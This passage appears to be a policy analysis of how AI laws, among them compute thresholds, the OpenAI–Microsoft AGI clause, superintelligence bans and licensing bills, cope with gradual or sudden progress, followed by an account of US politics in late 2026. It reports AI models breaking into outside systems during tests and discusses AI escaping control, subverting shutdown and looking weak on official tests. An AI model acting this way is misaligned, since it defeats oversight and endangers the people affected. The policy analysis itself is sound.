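The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

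Legislators could write these laws without believing that anything dramatic happens at the threshold. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations is practically the same as one trained with just under. The thresholds do rely on the assumption that capability rises fairly steadily with computation, which is close to Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity.

Gradual progress still makes such a threshold less effective, because better algorithms get the same performance out of less computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI software becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁵ ÷ 3^*t* operations after *t* years.

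| Years after the law | Operations needed to match a 10²⁵ model | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4% |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 0.4% |

If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, then after two years a developer could match the model that first worried legislators while staying far below the compute threshold and avoiding the duties that apply above it. The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds equals only about 2.1 years of such progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). If a model had just reached Biden's threshold when he signed the order in October 2023, a developer could have matched it by the end of 2025 with about 10²⁵ operations.

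The largest companies' newest models still stay above the threshold, because these companies use better algorithms to build better models and keep buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues' figures for cheaper chips and higher spending imply that the computation used in the biggest training runs grows about 3.75-fold each year, so a company that used 10²⁵ operations one year would use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ two years later. The threshold therefore keeps catching the newest models while it misses more and more models that match older ones but take less computation to train. That is acceptable if the main worry is what the most advanced model might do first, but it's a serious gap if the worry is that a model can help somebody make a pathogen, since such a model is as dangerous in 2028 as it was in 2026.

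Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but after five years they would be regulating training runs that many universities could afford. They could also let officials adjust it, as in the EU, where the European Commission can change the figure and can designate a model that falls below it. In the United States, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require models above 10²⁶ operations to undergo government testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. If approval took two years, algorithms would improve ninefold in that time.

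A threshold set in dollars loosens even faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices. If chips get 1.5 times cheaper and software three times more efficient each year, the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of 4.5 in one year and about 20 in two. A model that costs $2 billion to train today would then cost about $100 million in two years.

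Another objection, from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, is that capability and risk increasingly come not just from training but from the software and tools around a model and the computing power used to run it. For example, a company could connect a model below the 10²⁵ threshold to a laboratory's equipment and let a thousand copies work on one problem for a month, and none of this would count towards the threshold.

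A sudden break would be worse for these laws than any of this. If somebody found a training method a hundred times more efficient, a developer could immediately use 10²³ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁵. Many specialists think AGI requires some kind of breakthrough, which is the kind of advance compute thresholds are least likely to catch.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

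The best evidence of how AGI works as a legal trigger comes from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in 2019, and the agreement long included an "AGI clause" that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once the company built a system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when that had happened.

The clause treated AGI as a sudden threshold at which Microsoft would lose its right to extremely valuable software. The companies therefore had opposing incentives, since OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it for as long as possible. The later test of $100 billion in profits was an attempt to give them a threshold they could both measure.

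In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that the companies had agreed on another remedy. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. This settled who would decide, but the experts would still have had to choose one month in a steady trend as the moment AGI arrived. Microsoft's share was 20 per cent, so if OpenAI had been selling $50 billion of products a year, each month that the panel hesitated would have been worth more than $800 million to Microsoft.

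The companies removed the clause in April 2026, so the panel never had to rule. Payments now continue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of whether OpenAI's technology reaches AGI, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". The person added that Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

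The companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through rival cloud providers such as Amazon, and it was preparing to list its shares. So the change doesn't show that either company stopped believing in AGI. But the uncertainty mattered enough that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models partly to end it. Both companies had excellent lawyers, access to the systems and a strong interest in a workable definition. A court applying an AGI trigger to a dozen companies would know much less than they did.

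### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI before China. Its non-binding proposal included long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for AI equipment in defence supply. The plan treats AGI as a definite point to reach, though the spending would begin long before then. It makes most sense if whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting advantage.

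Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that the atomic bomb is a poor model for AGI. The Manhattan Project had a clear sign of success, because everyone present could see a nuclear explosion. The bomb also had immediate effects, helping to end a war and changing relations between the great powers. They argue that AGI would have no such clear sign, because no particular level of capability has special significance, and that its economic effects would have to wait until it spread through the economy. They conclude that a company's declaration that it had built AGI would not be "an actionable event" for businesses or governments.

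They also doubt that the winner could keep its lead. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to work on AI, most of them in private companies, so a government could hardly keep the methods secret. When they wrote, they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. They would rather governments compete at putting AI to use, where they thought America's real advantage lay because of its digitised firms, cloud computing and trained workers.

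The dispute is about how much a lead of a few months matters. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a country with a six-month lead has systems that can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rival's can. That is useful, but the rival will have the same systems half a year later. In the earlier example of runaway growth, by contrast, capability rose from 16 to 10,000 in slightly less than the last six months. A six-month lead could then be decisive, even if nobody could say on which day AGI had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they might be wrong about recursive self-improvement and want early-warning systems for it. They point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a system could meet such a definition and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition. A government that fears a runaway lead should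 therefore watch for automated AI research, which is not the goal of a race to "AGI".

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept the nuclear comparison but raise a different objection. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they say comparisons with electricity or the printing press understate the danger, but argue that if a country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would try to stop it. If the country lost control of its system, everyone would be at risk, and if it kept control, its rivals' survival would depend on its goodwill. The rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, by secretly interfering with training runs or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres.

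Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They cite earlier cases in which governments and thinkers considered such attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases are evidence of restraint as well as temptation.

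Gradual progress makes this kind of deterrence difficult because a rival needs to know which advance should trigger a response. If every new model is slightly better than the last, no single training run looks worth a war, and a country could reach a commanding position without provoking a response. If capability leapt in a few weeks inside one building, the rival might find out too late. The strategy works best between these extremes, when a dangerous project is large, slow and visible from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution.

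If progress stayed gradual, Congress would have no test for when to stop funding the Manhattan Project proposal. Much of the spending would still be useful, since power stations and chip factories keep their value whether or not AGI arrives at a single moment. The damage would come from calling it a "race", if that led both countries to cut corners in pursuit of a goal that neither could recognise.

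### Bans on superintelligence

Campaigners for a prohibition also rely on a threshold, which they want nobody to cross. The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning systems that would significantly outperform all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators in Britain and elsewhere, wants governments to make such a ban law.

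The most developed attempt in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. A company that broke the ban could face forced dissolution, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the current Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

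Published descriptions of the bill differ on which systems it would cover. In the summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version, in which a system must exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

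The difference is large. "Match or exceed across a broad range" describes a loose form of AGI. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey, which used a similar definition, thought that AGI already existed. If they are right, the broad version would outlaw products that people use every day. Genewein and colleagues, at the other extreme, reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts, so a company could go far past the sponsors' threshold without coming near this one.

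Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that American government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. If officials follow the instruction, official language may soon not help to distinguish superintelligence from ordinary AI, since the same term could refer to a spam filter and to a crime that carries 20 years in prison.

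The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But inspectors can weigh plutonium, and they know how much a bomb needs. An engineer whose systems improve by a few per cent each month has no comparable way to know when she has committed a crime. She also can't test whether a system could overthrow a government until she has built it. A ban on *development* therefore has to rely on predicting, before training, what the finished model will be able to do.

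Supporters reasonably answer that the law can draw its line well short of superintelligence. Casar said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, and according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, it would also prohibit abilities such as subverting a shutdown command. ControlAI has similarly proposed banning the steps that lead to superintelligence, including AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its computing environment. Inspectors could look for these without agreeing on what superintelligence is. The pause doesn't need a definition of superintelligence either, although somebody would still have to decide which systems count as "advanced".

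This answer mostly works, but it makes the ban broader. AI already writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, so "AI that improves AI" could cover ordinary programming tools unless the law said how much help is too much. A broader ban is easiest to justify if capabilities might jump. A rule that applies only after a finished model fails a test gives no protection from a model that escapes during the test, whereas a pause applies before the test. If progress is gradual, a pause gives up years of useful systems that regulators could have examined one at a time. Dario Amodei wants slower development but calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

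### Rules that respond to particular dangers

A law can restrict models that could help cause a disaster, regardless of how their intelligence compares with a person's, as in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

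Unlike a compute threshold, this trigger stays effective as algorithms improve. A model that could shut down a region's hospitals would meet the test whether it took 10²⁶ operations to train or 10²³, if the law covered its developer. But the framework behind the bill covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A small company that built an equally capable model three years later would not be covered.

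The word "imminent" may be the bill's weakest point. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk, and the Department of Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. This procedure protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and it is probably fast enough if dangerous abilities develop over several generations of models. But if they appear all at once in a model that thousands of firms already use, much of the harm could come before the hearing.

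Harm can also build up without any disaster. California's and New York's laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident, but a federal draft from June 2026 dropped that condition, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $10 million from each of 200 companies. The total is $2 billion, but no single theft comes near the $1 billion threshold. The federal draft could cover these thefts even though the state laws might not. Someone who expects AI to harm people gradually should care more about this change than about any definition of AGI.

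A rule's scope can matter as much as what it measures. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack began with an unreleased model during a test, so the bill might well not have covered it. An intelligence explosion would probably also begin with models that a laboratory kept for its own use. A law that applies only after a product launch might therefore not apply until after the most important changes had happened.

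### Reports and audits on a calendar

American states have mostly avoided deciding which models are too dangerous. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Tam notes in *United States*, a summary for businesses, that Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These laws use a compute threshold to decide whom they cover, but the duties then recur every year or with every incident, regardless of what the company's models can do by then.

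Yearly reports suit gradual change because they let a regulator follow a trend without having to recognise a turning point. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports signs of wider agreement on published safety plans. Such plans are popular partly because they require little of companies. A company must say how it will handle a danger and then do so, but it largely writes the plan itself.

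Even smooth progress is a problem for audits on a fixed schedule if it is fast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. An auditor who examined a system able to handle four-hour tasks would return a year later to find one that could handle 40-hour tasks, and most of the versions in between would not have been audited. The first audits in Illinois are also due a year after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best AI researchers.

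The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed in Congress by the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan, would have a federal testing centre track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, a process that might make progress abrupt. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could ask companies how much of their development work goes ahead without human review, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Such figures could help show whether faster progress comes from AI improving itself or from more investment. But Harrigan's office stressed that participation would remain voluntary, so companies could withhold alarming figures.

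### Limits on the speed of progress

Three bills in Congress as of December 2026 would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use.

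Under a licensing system, officials decide whether to approve each AI model separately. If progress is gradual and they compare each new model with the one they approved three months earlier, the difference will always look small, and they may never see a reason to refuse a model. They can avoid this by holding every model to a fixed standard, as the SAFE AI Act would.

The SAFE AI Act also directly addresses abrupt progress. CAISI could make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and could require a level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill doesn't rely on a prediction of whether AI will advance smoothly or in a leap, because CAISI could forbid a leap. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy,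 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes".

A limit on the speed of AI progress would require a good way to measure it, though, and the existing measures are poor. Google DeepMind couldn't rule out chance as the reason its own index rose faster after April 2026. If the law had capped growth at the old rate, neither the company nor the regulator could have said with confidence whether Google had broken it. The limit would also give developers a new reason to make their models look weak on the official tests.

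Limits on inputs are easier to check. California's governor has recommended that the state gain the power to cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research, according to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The legislature had not yet considered the plan in early December. Inspectors could audit chips and working hours far more reliably than intelligence. But the equation for automated research suggests a limit to what the cap can achieve:

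d*A*/d*t* = θ*c*^λ*A*^(1+λ−β)

The cap limits *c*, the stock of chips, but doesn't change the exponent of *A*, which determines whether growth runs away. If λ is 0.5, halving the chips slows progress by about 29 per cent at any given level of *A*, since 0.5^0.5 is 0.71. A loop that was going to run away would still do so, but later, unless the state kept tightening the cap.

A compulsory wait works differently. Amodei has suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Take the earlier series in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, so that infinitely many fit into 24 months. With a three-month wait after each, *n* doublings take

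24(1 − 2^(−*n*)) + 3*n* months

Under the rule, two doublings take 24 months and eight take about 48. Doublings can come no faster than one every three months, so runaway growth becomes close to ordinary exponential growth. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait and companies could make each new generation a larger step. It would also depend on every serious competitor obeying the rule, including those in other countries.

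All these measures involve delays, and how much a delay matters depends on how fast AI improves. At METR's November rate, the time horizon would grow as follows.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Incident reports in New York | 2% |
| 15 days | Incident reports in California | 10% |
| 90 days | Amodei's longest suggested wait, if other models kept improving | 76% |
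| 1 year | Audits in Illinois | About 10 times |
| 18 months | Most of the SAFE AI Act, after it becomes law | About 32 times |

The last row shows why Hashim and colleagues regard time as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. At the current rate, the time horizon would double five more times before the Act's limits on the speed of progress applied, although the rate may change and the time horizon doesn't measure danger. Until those limits applied, the government's main defence against a sudden jump would be the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model. A halt would take effect almost immediately, but somebody would have to notice the jump in time.

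## How does the expectation of a sudden break affect what governments do?

Whether anyone notices a jump in time depends partly on what officials are watching for. Critics think that expecting a sudden break makes officials watch for the wrong things. They say it distracts governments from the harm AI already does, leaves them waiting for a signal that may never come, or frightens them into hasty decisions. People may also stop believing warnings if a predicted break doesn't arrive on time. Researchers seem to have run experiments only on the claim about distraction. The best evidence on the others comes from the autumn of 2026, when American politicians had to decide within weeks how seriously to take predictions of catastrophe.

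### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of whether AI threatened humanity's existence had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. That year an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics feared that politicians would neglect harms that AI was already causing, such as biased software and deepfakes.

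Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All participants were American except for half of the second sample, who were British. Each participant saw either five headlines about AI threatening human existence, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the responses. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

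| What participants rated | Effect of the existential headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 in February, +0.25 in June | Yes, both times |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February, +0.12 in June | Only in February |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May, +0.07 in June | No |
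| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May, +0.11 in June | No, but the May result came very close |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The article's title slightly overstates the findings, since the results section reports only that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. But if reading about extinction made people care much less about deepfakes, these experiments should have been large enough to detect the effect.

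Hoes and Gilardi didn't study legislators, who have limited time to divide between dangers. A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislator who spends an hour on one has less time for the other. When Congress returned from its summer recess in September 2026, the House of Representatives had four working days left before members went home to campaign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The headlines were also about extinction, which people can fear without expecting it to come suddenly.

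To show that talk of extinction distracts governments from AI's present harms, critics would need to establish several causal steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each of them. For instance, some critics say that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then caused the talk. However, the paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

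California offers some evidence that fear of losing control of AI need not stop a government from passing laws on other technology issues. In September 2026, while that fear dominated the national debate, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, seven on data centres' use of energy, water and land, and 13 more on AI, including one that stops employers from leaving dismissals to AI alone (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills take months to reach a governor's desk, so these had probably gone most of the way before the alarm began.

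### Losing control without a decisive moment

A government that expects to lose control of AI in one dramatic event may put off acting until it sees one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose control of their societies without any such event or any jump in AI's abilities.

They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another, which may matter more, is that these systems can't run without people. A state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order.

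States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could have a similar effect everywhere. If AI does most of the work, it will also generate most of the tax revenue, and the state will lose a reason to invest in its people. If AI also runs surveillance and weapons, the government will have less to fear from protests.

A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and a ministry does the same because AI is faster and cheaper. Nobody has to plan the overall result. Every system may do exactly what its operator asked, in which case there is no malfunctioning system to switch off.

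Some obvious remedies move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone they have put out of work. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state for income, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. Regulating culture more strictly could protect people from manipulative AI content, but it would give the government more power over what citizens read and believe. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

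Governments might get no warning from the usual statistics. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues show, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them, so a finance minister who watched wages would see good news for years. Budgets could be just as hard to interpret. If taxes on work supplied 80 per cent of a government's revenue and that share fell by four points a year, it would be down to 20 per cent after 15 years, but no single budget would mark the point at which the state stopped needing its citizens.

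Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to measure the change directly, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether people can still understand new laws. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

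This research doesn't show that any government is waiting for a dramatic event. The closest it comes is the observation that most work on AI's extreme risks, including safety tests and policy frameworks, is about deliberate misuse or an abrupt takeover.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such scenarios are too passive. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress a revolt. But it could do so only late in the process, and people would probably start to resist much earlier, while employers and governments still needed them. Resistance can also fail, and the Luddites' direct effect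 was short-lived.

Jedlička adds that the expectation of AGI could itself cause an abrupt change, which he calls a "social singularity". He compares it to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money and so make it fail. Strikes, sabotage or political upheaval might come before AGI if enough people became convinced that it was about to take their jobs or their lives. A government could then face a sudden break in society even though AI was improving gradually.

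### Alarm and haste

People who fear a catastrophe may accept almost any measure that promises to prevent it. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, recall the "1 percent doctrine" of Dick Cheney, the American vice president during the attacks of 11 September 2001. He held that the government had to act on even a remote risk if the consequences would be terrible enough. Evan Hubinger estimates the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, far above Cheney's threshold.

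The doctrine requires a government to act but does not specify what it should do or when it should stop. A 1 per cent chance of disaster might seem to justify an audit, a ban or an attack on another country's data centres, which could start a war.

Belief in a decisive moment makes companies rush, as it does rival governments. *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that experts in the industry believe the first company to master recursive self-improvement will pull so far ahead that no competitor can catch up. Someone who believes this has a strong reason not to wait for a safety test. President Trump applied the same reasoning to countries when he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

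There is less evidence of haste in regulation. Members of Congress responded to the alarm of September 2026 with many proposals within days, but no law followed in the next three months. Hillary Clinton wanted a commission to work out how to regulate AI, and wanted it "on warp speed", a reference to the programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. A rushed commission does much less damage than a rushed ban, because Congress does not have to follow its recommendations.

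Delay is also risky. Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser whom Ezra Klein interviewed about AGI, told Sanger and Volz that there are only two ways to respond to exponential growth, "too early or too late", and that the world had missed its chance to be too early. He exaggerates, since a law can be too late for one danger and in time for the next. But if AI improves quickly, the time between a danger becoming obvious and a serious accident may be too short to draft a careful law.

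### When the break doesn't arrive on time

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post and agreed with it.

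Sacks argued that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he saw several companies with models of similar ability, which kept overtaking one another and were good at different things. People still had to give the models goals and check their work. He concluded that predictions of mass unemployment were as overhyped as AGI itself, though he admitted that this could change.

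His evidence did count against the idea that a take-off had already begun. If one company's AI had been improving itself explosively, the others shouldn't have been able to overtake it. It was much weaker evidence against a take-off beginning later. Someone who had given that a 20 per cent chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly, should lower her estimate for the remaining nine only to 18.4 per cent (18 ÷ 98) after one quiet year. The early stages may also look ordinary. In the earlier numerical example, exponential and runaway growth differed by only about 8 per cent after six months.

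Sacks also treated a rapid take-off as the basis of all serious warnings. Seven months earlier, Kulveit and colleagues had published a warning that does not depend on one. They expect competition between several companies, which Sacks found reassuring, to be one of the forces that push people out of decision-making.

Thirteen months after Sacks's post, several American companies were still competing at the frontier, as he had hoped, but the heads of three of them were calling for slower development. Sacks rejected their warnings too. This time he mainly attacked the companies' motives, saying that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. His case shows that an opponent of regulation can use the lack of a take-off as an argument, but not that it had made anyone stop listening to warnings.

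A warning with a short deadline is the easiest to discredit. If no swarm of bots has taken over the internet by September 2027, critics will probably call Dario Amodei's September 2026 warning a false alarm, even though he was describing what AI might be able to do, and even if better security prevented it. Hubinger's estimate is harder to discredit, but also harder to test, because a single quiet year is close to what it predicts.

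### The American debate from September to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The federal government already had a voluntary 30-day safety review for new models, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for the industry to slow down.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon left the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, lists some of the proposals members of Congress made the next day. The Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, the Democrat Ro Khanna called for a new regulatory agency, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks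 with China. Bernie Sanders, whose allies were already pushing for a ban on superintelligence, invited colleagues to a private briefing.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay that urged AI companies to slow down in making their models more capable. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Like Amodei, Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access to his company's systems, but Musk did not.

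Republican leaders were divided. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said on 13 September that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted lawmakers to handle AI as they had handled past technologies. The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks.

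Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, which is roughly what a joint slowdown requires. The suit therefore gave each company a reason to act alone or to wait for the government. OpenAI still paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later it said that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

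Trump met the industry's leaders on 29 September and signed an accord with six companies. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and independent committees to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no legal force (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). Its text left open the possibility that the promises would later become law. That same day, he also signed the order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's official term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). A Quinnipiac University poll published that day found that only 25 per cent of respondents approved of his handling of AI, fewer than approved of his handling of the economy or the conflict with Iran (Báo Hà Tĩnh, *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*).

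Republican senators had blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly, and in October attention turned to the elections. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Later that month, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to write bills and help investigate AI failures.

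In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. At METR's November rate, AI's time horizon grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks, so the delay was short but not trivial, provided competitors didn't use it to get ahead.

By early December, Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models. Three serious bills were under consideration, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could pass. The White House was still setting deadlines for its accord. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration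 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The new laws came from the states. In addition to the bills on children, workers and data centres, Newsom had signed two in early September that set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These two laws will matter whether AI improves gradually or in a leap, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a model.

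### What moved the politicians?

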